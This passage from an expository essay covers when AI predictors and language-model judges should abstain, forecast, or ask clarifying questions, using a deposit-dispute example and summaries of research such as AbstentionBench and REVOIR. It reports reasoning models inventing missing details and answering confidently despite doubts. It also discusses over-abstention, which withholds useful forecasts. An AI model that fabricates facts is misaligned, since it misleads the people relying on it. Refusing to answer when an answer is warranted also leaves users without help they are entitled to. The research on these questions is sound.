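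In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a method that combines the votes of several AI judges and can pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. They found that a single confidence threshold works badly across different models. A model whose scores stay close to the middle never reaches the threshold, so in effect it always abstains. Their method gives each model its own threshold, then raises or lowers all of them in proportion.

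Their guarantee limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the predictor doesn't answer. If a predictor answers 600 of 1,000 disputes and gets 60 wrong, its errors are 6% of all cases and 10% of its answers. If it answers only 100 and gets 60 wrong, its errors are still 6% of all cases, but 60% of its answers.

Confidence can become a poor guide when there are many options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked AI judges to pick the answer people liked best from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. For a small Llama model on chatbot conversations, this reversal occurred in 24% of pairs with five candidates and 46% with 20, close to the 50% expected if confidence carried no information. Reversals were much less frequent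 when the judge made a shortlist before choosing. If the shortlist contains people's favourite 90% of the time and the final choice is right 90% of the time when it does, overall agreement is at least 81%. This guarantee assumes that the shortlist is more reliable when the judge is more confident, which the data supported.

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the threshold on some chatbots' answers and applying it to answers from others. They still met their targets more than 90% of the time. A change in how people write could be more disruptive. If every tenant used the writing assistant described earlier, no complaint would mention an inventory, every forecast would be 58%, and the scheme would send all 1,000 complaints to panels.

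### The case against frequent abstention

A forecast of 58% is uncertain but still useful to many people. Suppose the landlord offers the tenant 500 to settle. The expected award is 580, so a tenant who can afford the risk might refuse, while one who needs the money might accept. If the predictor abstains, neither tenant has a figure to compare with the offer.

Handing a case over also helps only if the recipient can do better. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the panel's ruling settles the matter. Suppose the case goes instead to a member of staff who must predict that ruling, and whose work also costs 30. If this person is wrong with probability *h*, handing over costs 30 + 100*h*, which is less than 42 only if *h* is below 12%. Someone with the full file is wrong 10% of the time, so the total is 40 and handing over is barely worthwhile. Someone who has only the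 complaint is working from the same inadequate input as the original prediction and is wrong at least 42% of the time, so the total is at least 72.

People's time is limited too. If the panels can hear only 300 of the 1,000 disputes, the scheme cannot abstain on all 400 silent complaints, even if abstaining on all of them is optimal under Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* addresses this by limiting how often the predictor may abstain.

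The risk that people can mistake a number for knowledge seems a weak reason to abstain, but it is a good reason to say what the number is based on and which fact could change it. A 58% based on a thousand past disputes looks the same as a 58% that a language model made up, and a tenant who hears "58%" may not realise that a single document will probably decide the case. Abstaining is easier to justify when software would act on the prediction automatically and nobody would read the explanation.

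### How language models respond when a fact is missing

Chow's rule assumes that the predictor detects its own uncertainty, but language models often answer even when information they need is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The category closest to missing evidence is "underspecified context", where the question would be answerable if the text gave more details. Some of these questions are maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted.

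The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores themselves may be out of date. On one medical dataset, the models hardly ever abstained when they should have. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often they abstained correctly. Training two models to reason at length before answering made them abstain correctly 24% less often, on average. These two models often invented the missing detail, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped models both with and without this training.

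Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. By this definition, "58%, depending on whether there was a signed inventory" would probably count as abstention, although it is the correct forecast. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a model detects missing information, but not whether it can give a good probability.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether reasoning models notice that a question is unanswerable but answer anyway. They gave five models maths problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of them. The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had originally repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space,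 it could correctly say "I don't know" at one of these points.

Liu and colleagues also asked the interrupted models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. But the question itself revealed that the problem was unanswerable, so these explanations are weak evidence that the models had already noticed. The models' internal activations provide better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier using these activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time for most of the models. Using this signal to prompt the models to abstain raised abstention rates to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most 2.5 percentage points.

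Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared models with people. The 83 participants whose data they analysed spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did. The models typically noticed the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. The researchers therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalises the unnecessary part:

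reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences in total and then abstains correctly scores 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences instead, it scores 0.917.

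Training with the new reward raised the rate of correct abstention by about 15 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 17.5 according to its results section. It also shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. But rewarding correct responses alone, with no penalty for length, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so much of the improvement in abstention may have come from practice on them, and the clearer benefit of the new reward is shorter reasoning.

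In *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026), a model reads only the reasoning behind an answer and reconstructs the question it seems to address. If the reconstructed question differs too much from the original, the system abstains. For example, if a predictor had assumed that a signed inventory existed, the reconstructed complaint would probably mention one. The method beat all five alternatives in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. It is designed to catch invented details, so it might not flag a predictor that reasons correctly from the complaint and arrives at 58%.

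### Checking whether the input is sufficient

Another approach is to judge the input before trusting the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model with a question. They call the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The check doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can use it on new questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 test cases.

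Such a check could distinguish between the complaint about the stain and the one that omits the inventory, even though both have a 58% forecast. Deciding whether the missing fact is worth finding requires a separate calculation.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many good answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two possible answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict errors, and used a threshold on that prediction to decide when to abstain. For the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy on those questions by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, but in some tests it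 made no difference.

A context can contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models passages that either lacked the answer or contained a false one. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage had been altered to support a false answer. They repeated the false answer in 63% of those replies. Comparing each answer with what the model said without any passages reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also rejected many correct answers. Similarly, if a tenant falsely states that no inventory exists, the complaint looks complete, and a sufficiency check would not flag it for a panel.

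## Deciding whether a missing fact is worth asking for

When a complaint does not mention an inventory, the deposit scheme can predict the ruling at an average cost of 42 or hold a hearing for 30. It could also call the landlord and ask whether a signed inventory exists. Suppose the call costs 15 in staff time and the landlord answers truthfully. With the answer, the scheme's prediction is wrong only 10% of the time, which costs 10 on average. The total is 25, so asking is the cheapest option.

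### The value of information

The value of information is the expected cost of the best decision now, minus the expected cost of the best decision after learning the fact. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) cites Ronald Howard's 1966 work for the idea, and describes the value as the most a decision-maker should pay to observe the fact before deciding. Write *C*(*a*, *V*) for the cost of action *a* when the verdict is *V*. Then

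VOI(*z*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> E[*C*(*a*, *V*) | *x*] − E[ min<sub>*a*</sub> E[*C*(*a*, *V*) | *x*, *z*] ]

In the first term, the scheme picks one action without knowing *z*. In the second, it picks the best action for each possible answer, and the outer average weights the results by the probability of each answer. If the scheme had to predict, the inventory would be worth 42 − 10 = 32. Since it can also hold a hearing for 30, the inventory is worth 30 − 10 = 20, and the scheme should ask for it if asking costs less than 20.

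| Cost of an error | Cost of a hearing | Cost of asking | Total if it predicts now | Total if it holds a hearing | Total if it asks first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 15 | 42 | 30 | 25 | Ask |
| 100 | 30 | 25 | 42 | 30 | 35 | Hearing |
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 42 | 50 | 45 | Predict |
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 8.4 | 30 | 17 | Predict |
| 400 | 30 | 15 | 168 | 30 | 45 | Hearing |

In the last row, a 10% chance of error has an expected cost of 40, so the scheme would hold a hearing whatever the landlord said, and his answer is worth nothing. Higher stakes therefore don't always make a fact more valuable. When a hearing costs 30, the value of knowing about the inventory peaks at about 23, when an error costs about 71, and falls to zero once an error costs 300.

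Asking is also useless for the 600 complaints out of 1,000 that already say whether an inventory exists. If the scheme asks only about the other 400, its average cost per complaint is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, compared with 18 if it sends those 400 to panels.

In the standard theory, the value of information is never negative if we ignore the burden of asking for it. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that extra observations cannot lower the best expected result, intuitively because a decision-maker can always ignore an answer.

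### Informative facts that change nothing

The fact described earlier moves the forecast from 78% to 90% in six cases out of ten and to 60% in the other four. It never changes the best guess, so it has no decision value for anyone who has to predict. But a scheme that can hold a hearing at a cost of 30 would do so when the forecast is 60%, because predicting then has an expected cost of 40. The fact therefore lowers the scheme's expected cost from 22 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18, which makes it worth 4.

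A choice between two actions has a threshold probability above which one action is better. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first presented in 1991) that a fact is worthless if every possible answer leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold. The tenant's adviser described earlier predicts a win only above 75%, so the adviser would gain nothing from a fact that moved the forecast from 58% to either 70% or 40%.

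A fact can even change how well things will turn out without changing what to do. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a sweet factory with out-of-date prices for two ingredients, glucose syrup and maltose. The best achievable profit is $2,800, but it would appear to be $3,250 with the old syrup price and $5,110 with the old maltose price. The best blend is the same with either syrup price, so asking for the correct one doesn't help, but correcting the maltose price changes the blend. When Tang and colleagues paired useful facts with similar-sounding useless ones, language models uncovered the useful ones only slightly more often.

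Tang and colleagues measure a fact's importance by regret, the loss that even the safest plan might suffer if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. Calculating regret doesn't require probabilities. Either prediction of the deposit verdict could lose 80 more than necessary, so the regret is 80. It would still be 80 if only one such tenancy in a thousand had an inventory, although the expected value of asking would then be just 0.08. Regret is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but it can make a very unlikely possibility seem worth asking about.

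### Information gain and decision value

Another way to choose a question is by information gain, the expected reduction in entropy. *CLAIM* (2026), for instance, selects the clarifying question with the highest gain. To see how this can go wrong, suppose the scheme could ask either of two other questions about the silent complaint:

- Did the landlord send the tenant an itemised list of the damage? In 70% of cases he did not, and the forecast rises to 70%. In the other 30% he did, and it falls to 30%.
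- Has the landlord admitted in writing that the damage was old? In 10% of cases he has, and the forecast rises to 94%. Otherwise it falls to 54%.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value with hearings at 30 | Value without hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised list | 0.10 | 0 | 12 |
| Written admission | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Signed inventory | 0.51 | 20 | 32 |

Asking about the list saves nothing when a hearing is available, because the best guess is still wrong 30% of the time whatever the answer, so predicting costs 30, the same as a hearing. Asking about a written admission saves 24 in the one case out of ten where there is one, because the scheme can then predict at a cost of 6 instead of holding a hearing. Without hearings, asking about the list is more useful. It lowers the expected cost from 42 to 30, while asking about an admission changes nothing because "upheld" is the best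 guess either way.

Information gain puts the list first in both situations. It is also measured in bits, so it cannot be compared directly with the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise such methods for ignoring the stakes of the decision. Their method subtracts the cost of asking from each question's decision value and asks the question with the highest result, if that result is positive.

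Information gain is still a reasonable guide for someone who publishes forecasts without knowing how readers will use them, because it equals the value of information for a forecaster penalized by the log score.

### Answers that may be false

Suppose the landlord's answer is right only 80% of the time, whether or not an inventory exists. He then says there is no inventory in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases. He is right in 86% of those cases, so the forecast rises to 79%. In the other 44% of cases he says there is one, and the forecast falls only to 32%. Predicting "rejected" would then cost 32, more than the 30 for a hearing, so the scheme holds a hearing. The expected cost is 0.56 × 21.4 + 0.44 × 30 = 25.2, and the answer is worth 4.8 instead of 20.

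At a cost of 15, the scheme should no longer ask. The answer would have to be right about 94% of the time for asking to be as good as a hearing. An answer that is right less than two-thirds of the time is worth nothing, although it still changes the forecast.

Landlords have a reason to claim that an inventory exists. Suppose those who have one always say so, and half of those who don't have one claim that they do. The landlords' answers are then right only 70% of the time, but they are worth 6.0, more than the answers that were right 80% of the time. Every landlord who says there is no inventory is telling the truth, so the scheme can trust that answer.

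The scheme does much better if it requests a copy of the inventory. Suppose 90% of landlords who have an inventory send it. If no copy arrives, there is probably no inventory, and the forecast is 85%.

| What the scheme relies on | Forecast if it suggests no inventory | Forecast if it suggests an inventory | Value | Total cost if asking costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful answer | 90% | 10% | 20 | 25 |
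| An answer that is right 80% of the time | 79% | 32% | 4.8 | 40.2 |
| A self-serving answer | 90% | 44% | 6.0 | 39 |
| A request for a copy | 85% | 10% | 16.8 | 28.2 |

In economics, the "unraveling" argument explains why a failure to produce evidence is so revealing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the argument and traces it to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience assumes that silent firms have something worse to report. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. The argument works only if the audience can verify the evidence, so a copy of the inventory is more useful than the landlord's word.

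*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) adds that the decision-maker must know what each party wants and be suitably sceptical. A less sophisticated decision-maker can sometimes rely on competition between parties with strongly opposed interests. In a deposit dispute, that means asking the tenant as well as the landlord.

Asking for a missing fact can also change the answer. A landlord who learns that the case depends on an inventory may forge one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee that free information is worth having fails in strategic situations, where the decision-maker's actions affect the thing they are uncertain about. A general request for all the evidence reveals less about what the case depends on than a question about the inventory.

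Honest people also leave out facts. Tang and colleagues gave volunteers notes containing the facts that a planning system needed. In 43% of their replies to wrong plans, the volunteers rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. If a landlord failed to mention the inventory that often, whether or not one existed, a single call would be worth 0.57 × 20 = 11.4, which is less than it costs.

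### Facts that matter only together

To prove that a tenant caused damage, a landlord may need evidence of the property's condition at both the start and the end of the tenancy. Suppose a different complaint mentions neither a signed inventory nor a check-out report. Each exists in 70% of such disputes, independently of the other. Panels uphold 10% of complaints when the landlord has both documents and 90% otherwise. The forecast probability that the panel will uphold this complaint is therefore about 51%, so if the scheme asked about neither document, it would hold a hearing at a cost of 30.

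Asking only about the inventory is worth 6, because the answer helps only in the 30% of disputes without one, where the scheme can predict at a cost of 10 instead of holding a hearing at a cost of 30. If an inventory exists, the report is still unknown and a hearing is still cheapest. Asking only about the report is also worth 6. If each question costs 8, neither seems worth asking on its own, but both answers together are worth 20 and cost only 16. Asking about the inventory first, and about the report only if the inventory exists, is better still, with an average total cost of 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (8 + 10) = 23.6.

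Evaluating one question at a time would miss this plan and lead to a hearing. Krause and Guestrin give a more extreme example, in which the first answer has no value on its own. A label is equally likely to be positive or negative, and two independent observations are each right 75% of the time. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. After one observation, guessing earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, no better than abstaining. With two observations, the decision-maker can guess when they agree and abstain otherwise. Both are right 9/16 of the time and both are wrong 1/16 of the time, so the expected gain is 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16.

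Facts can also make each other redundant. In a shared-ride planning task, Tang and colleagues found that one vehicle's early return time had a regret of 0.353 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it was the only change to the records, but 0.007 once the planner knew everything else. Between the same two conditions, the regret for a limit on the length of each ride rose from 0 to 0.141. Ranking facts by their separate values can therefore waste questions as well as miss useful pairs.

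Checking every possible sequence of questions quickly becomes impractical, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of facts. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the exact value of one set of observations is intractable in some simple models. As a compromise, when no single question is worth its cost, Heckerman and colleagues suggest ranking the questions by value minus cost, then calculating the joint value of the first two, the first three and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, they ask the first question and repeat the calculation. In the example, this method correctly selects the question about the inventory.

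One-step calculations may still be good enough in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which this shortcut did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a system for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Recent work on AI assistants still uses it. For example, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values a question as if the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer. The shortcut seems riskiest when a verdict depends on several pieces of evidence at once, as many slow judgments do.

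### Facts that the predictor cannot name

Calculating the value of a question requires a list of its possible answers. If nobody has thought of the deciding fact, there is no question to evaluate. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, observes that people cannot assign probabilities to particular things they have never conceived of, but can still assign one to "something new turns up". One family of rules puts the chance that the next case brings something new at

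(α*k* + θ) / (*n* + θ)

where *n* is the number of cases so far and *k* is the number of different things seen in them. The parameter θ reflects how likely novelty seemed at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelties suggest more to come.

Suppose the scheme's staff read 100 closed files, note the deciding fact in each, and find six different kinds. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that Schipper traces to Augustus De Morgan in 1838. Under this rule, the chance that the next dispute depends on a seventh kind is 1/101, or about 1%. With α = 0.5 and the same θ, it is 4/101, or about 4%. Choosing the parameters is a matter of judgment. The formula also assumes that new cases arise much as old ones did, so it would be unreliable after a change in housing law.

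Even a rough figure helps in valuing an open question, such as "Is there anything else the panel should know?" *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a decision-maker who gives some weight to discovering something unforeseeable and multiplies that weight by a best guess at the discovery's value. If the weight is 4% and the discovery would save 20, the same as the inventory, the open question is worth about 0.8. That justifies an extra line in a letter the scheme is already sending, but not a separate phone call. The question is worth more if the landlord knows which evidence matters and the scheme does not.

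Unawareness also weakens the claim that free information can't hurt. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that the value can be negative for someone who is unaware of some possibilities, because they may misunderstand what they learn. For example, a predictor told that an inventory is undated, but unaware that panels disregard undated inventories, might confidently predict "rejected" when it would otherwise have sent the case to a hearing.

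### Facts that cannot be had

Sometimes asking is not an option at any reasonable cost. What to do then depends on why the fact is out of reach.

The panel may see a confidential fact that the predictor cannot. If the inventory is in a sealed file, for example, a forecast of 58% is still correct, and a conditional report would also be useful to anyone with access to the file. The predictor may also be able to ask a narrower question, such as whether a signed inventory exists, without asking for its contents. Dong and colleagues argue that people should be able to decline questions and that systems should collect as little sensitive information as possible. A refusal may be evidence, but if people often refuse for privacy reasons, it is weak evidence about the inventory.

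A lost document is different because the panel will not see it either. If both sides agree they signed an inventory but nobody can find a copy, and the panel rules as if the inventory never existed, the forecast should be 90%. The predictor needs to know whether anyone can produce the inventory at the hearing. Learning only that one was signed could make the forecast worse.

Some missing facts do not exist yet. The landlord may not have replied to the complaint, or a surveyor may be due to inspect the property next week. The scheme should then wait if the fact is worth the delay. If it cannot wait, abstaining and sending the case to a hearing may not help, because a hearing held today would also lack the surveyor's report.

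In all these cases somebody, such as the tenant with a settlement offer of 500, may still have to decide now. Refusing to forecast would not make the inventory easier to obtain, and it would withhold what past disputes show about similar complaints. The forecaster should explain which fact is missing and why nobody can supply it, so that the tenant doesn't delay the decision hoping for an answer.

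The scheme can still use the value of information to prepare for future disputes. Not knowing about the inventory costs it 20 for each of the 400 complaints that don't mention it, or 8,000 per 1,000 disputes. It could therefore spend up to that much on having landlords file a copy of the inventory when each tenancy begins, before there is a dispute that either side wants to win.

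## Systems that ask for the missing fact

In the examples so far, we supplied the possible answers to each question, their probabilities and the forecast after each answer. A system that receives only the tenant's complaint has to work these out itself. It must also detect that something is missing, and stop asking when further answers would not be worth the effort of getting them.

### ClarifyDelphi

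The first close match to this problem came from research on moral judgment. Delphi is a language model that learned from 1.7 million examples of people's views on everyday conduct. It reads a short description of an act and gives the probabilities that the act is bad, acceptable or good. The verdict often depends on details that the description omits. Offering someone a cup of coffee is kind if the person is a colleague but irresponsible if the person is a toddler. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to ask for such details:

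1. A question model reads the situation and writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. An answer model imagines one answer that strengthens the usual judgment ("a colleague") and one that weakens it ("a toddler"). A filter discards answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. Another model merges each answer into the description, and Delphi judges both versions.
4. The question model receives a reward that grows with the divergence between Delphi's two sets of probabilities.

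"When did you offer it?" earns little, because the time of day hardly affects the judgment.

The question model first learned from about 33,000 questions written by crowd workers, five for each situation. Two or more workers asked exactly the same question in only 10% of situations, so there is seldom a single correct question to learn.

To test the system, Pyatkin and colleagues showed raters its questions about 500 new situations. The raters judged each situation, then tried to think of one answer that would support their judgment and one that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34% for the same kind of model without the reward and 37% for a model that always asked "why".

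Another version generated several questions and selected the one with the greatest divergence. The simulated answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgment 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but the raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. So the questions that most change a predictor's output are not always the ones that would change a person's mind.

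The reward also doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies. This would equal the question's information gain if the two imagined answers were the only possible ones and equally likely. For the inventory question, the two forecasts are 90–10 and 10–90, and the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The true information gain is almost the same, 0.51 bits, because the two answers are about equally likely.

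Suppose the system could instead ask whether anyone filmed the damage. In 1% of disputes, a video clears the tenant, and panels uphold 98% of those complaints. In another 1%, a video shows the tenant causing the damage, and panels uphold 2%. In the remaining 98%, there is no video, and the chance that the panel upholds the complaint stays at about 58%. The divergence between the two imagined answers is 0.86 bits, so this question earns a higher reward than the one about the inventory, although its true information gain is only 0.02 bits. If an error costs 100 and a hearing costs 30, asking about a video is worth 0.56, compared with 20 for asking about the inventory.

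### Detecting that something is missing

ClarifyDelphi generates a question for every situation it receives. The system in *CLAIM* first determines whether a question is necessary, using disagreement between models as a sign that a request is incomplete. To create training examples, five different language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45, the request probably needs a clarifying question. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.50 when just one of the five answers differs, so a request passes this test as clear only if all five answers have the same meaning. A separate model checks whether the request lacks essential information, and another resolves any conflict between the two signals.

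A single small model then learns from about 10,000 of these examples, so the finished system doesn't have to run five models for each request. On three benchmarks, it decided correctly whether to ask 82%, 87% and 65% of the time. An earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples scored 81%, 90% and 64%. Both signals seem useful, since on the first benchmark a version trained on both scored 80%, compared with 75% for the disagreement signal alone and 73% for the separate judgment alone.

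Disagreement between models is a poor guide to missing evidence in the deposit dispute, because five good models would all give the best guess, "upheld", so the entropy of their answers would be zero. The second signal could still flag the complaint, but only if the model producing it had learned that panels care about inventories.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably lead a model to ask for the missing fact. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, ambiguous questions and the option to ask what the user meant. At all but the lowest levels of reasoning effort, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly.

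### Choosing the deciding fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can identify the one missing fact that would make a problem solvable. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many are left. The right question to ask is how many she had at first. Each problem comes with a list of possible questions, so the model only has to choose one, and researchers can mark its choice right or wrong.

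| Type of problem | Highest score |
|---|---|
| School maths written as equations | 99% |
| School maths in words | 94% |
| Logic puzzles about a person's traits | 50% |
| Planning how to restack blocks | 47% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are probably a poor guide to current models. A more lasting result is that solving a problem and finding the gap in it are partly separate skills. When Li and colleagues counted only the problems a model could solve once given the missing fact, the best score on the planning problems rose to just 54%, and scores on the logic puzzles hardly changed. A simple program that searched the possibilities step by step found the right question in 94% of the planning problems and nearly all the logic puzzles.

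These problems are simpler than slow judgments partly because the right fact settles the answer completely, so a model doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. In the slow judgment about an inventory, learning whether the inventory exists still leaves a 10% chance of error.

*LAVOIR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) describes a model that sends customers' messages to the right department. A customer who writes "My information was shared without permission, what can I do?" may need the data-protection team or the legal team, depending on details that the message omits. The model receives the message, the departments and a list of facts it could ask about. In a single pass that takes about 31 milliseconds, it gives a probability for each department and predicts how much the correct department's probability would rise if the customer supplied each fact.

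To train it, the researchers wrote rules that assign a department to every complete set of facts. A language model then wrote opening messages that reveal only some of the facts. Each message appears with two to four complete sets of facts consistent with it. For each set, a program reveals one hidden fact and records how much the probability of the correct department rises or falls. Because the same message comes with different hidden facts, the model being trained learns to predict the average change, weighted by how common each answer is.

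In the deposit dispute, a forecast of 58% gives the eventual verdict an average probability of 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.513. Once the system knows whether an inventory exists, the average rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.820. Asking about the inventory therefore raises the average by 0.307, compared with only 0.009 for asking about a video.

Like information gain, this measure leaves out the costs of errors and hearings, so it also ranks the question about an itemised list of damage (0.067) above the one about the landlord's written admission (0.029). But when a hearing costs 30, only asking about the admission saves the scheme anything.

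On new messages of the kinds it had trained on, LAVOIR chose the right department 75% of the time while asking an average of at most half a question per conversation. It would have been right 61% of the time without asking and 66% with randomly chosen questions. From zero to two questions, it did as well as a program that calculated each question's exact value from the rules. It did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of message. On a test set of these, where some messages came with one or two questions already answered, test versions of the model chose the right department only 51% or 52% of the time, although 67% was possible.

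CLAIM chooses between three candidate questions by simulating an answer to each and measuring how much that answer reduces disagreement among five models. On one benchmark, this step raised the share of questions about the right topic from 43% to 55%. However, CLAIM simulates only one answer per question, whereas true information gain is an average over all possible answers. If the simulated landlord happened to mention a video, the question about videos would look far more useful than it is.

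### Stopping in time

LAVOIR asks its best question if that question's predicted value exceeds a set threshold, up to two questions. Otherwise it picks a department, or passes the case to a person if the choice is still too uncertain. In a test on familiar kinds of message, one version passed 18% of conversations to a person and picked the right department for about 97% of the rest.

An early version asked far too often. Yılmaz and colleagues tried it on the opening requests from a public collection of service dialogues, such as booking a ride, where the missing details could not change the correct category. It would have asked a question in 93% of cases. They solved most of the problem with a simple limit. If a calibrated model gives the options probabilities *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, no answer can raise the average probability of the correct option by more than

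1 − Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub>²

This is 0.487 for a 58–42 forecast but about 0.02 for a 99–1 forecast. If every predicted value had been kept below the limit, the model would have asked in 9% of cases.

The researchers also gave the model the first exchange from each of 918 recorded conversations between customers and human agents. Accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points in the conversations where the model would have asked a question, and did not change significantly in the others. Because the agents chose what to say, this is evidence about when to ask, but not about LAVOIR's choice of question.

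The limit depends on the model's calibration: in the recorded conversations, the model was wrong in 19% of the cases where it was at least 99% confident, and the limit kept it from asking in those cases. For slow judgments, the limit can also be too loose. It is 0.487 for the stain dispute as well, even though no question would help there because the panels disagree about the same evidence. LAVOIR's rules give every complete set of facts exactly one correct department, so its training contains no such cases.

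*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask the user a question. The system keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants, and a language model proposes possible questions. For each question, the system predicts how the user would reply under each guess and estimates how good its final response would be after that reply. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort of reading and answering it.

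The main test used ambiguous factual questions. A language model played the user, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results with a small Llama model:

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary prompting, with the option to ask | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, medium budget | 4.0 | 0.544 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
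| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Correct answer supplied | 0 | 0.619 |

When the system chose questions by information gain, it asked many more questions without giving better answers, because it kept reducing its uncertainty after this stopped being useful. REVOIR's advantage over ordinary prompting was tiny here, but it was larger with some stronger models, which asked almost no questions without REVOIR.

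In the second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

REVOIR also asks less when users can correct a wrong answer afterwards. A deposit scheme could likewise tell both sides that it intends to uphold the complaint unless the landlord sends a signed inventory within two weeks. Most landlords who have one would presumably send it, and nobody would have to call those who don't. This works only if the people who hold the evidence hear about the prediction before anyone acts on it.

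Systems can also stop asking questions too early. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and its reward was the share of removed details that appeared in its final description.

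Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the assistant asked exactly one question per missing detail. Without any questions, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they usually asked too few questions, and the share fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Their training had always fixed the number of questions, so they had never practised deciding when to stop.

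### Real people and simulated answerers

Only one of these five systems has put its questions to real people in a measured test.

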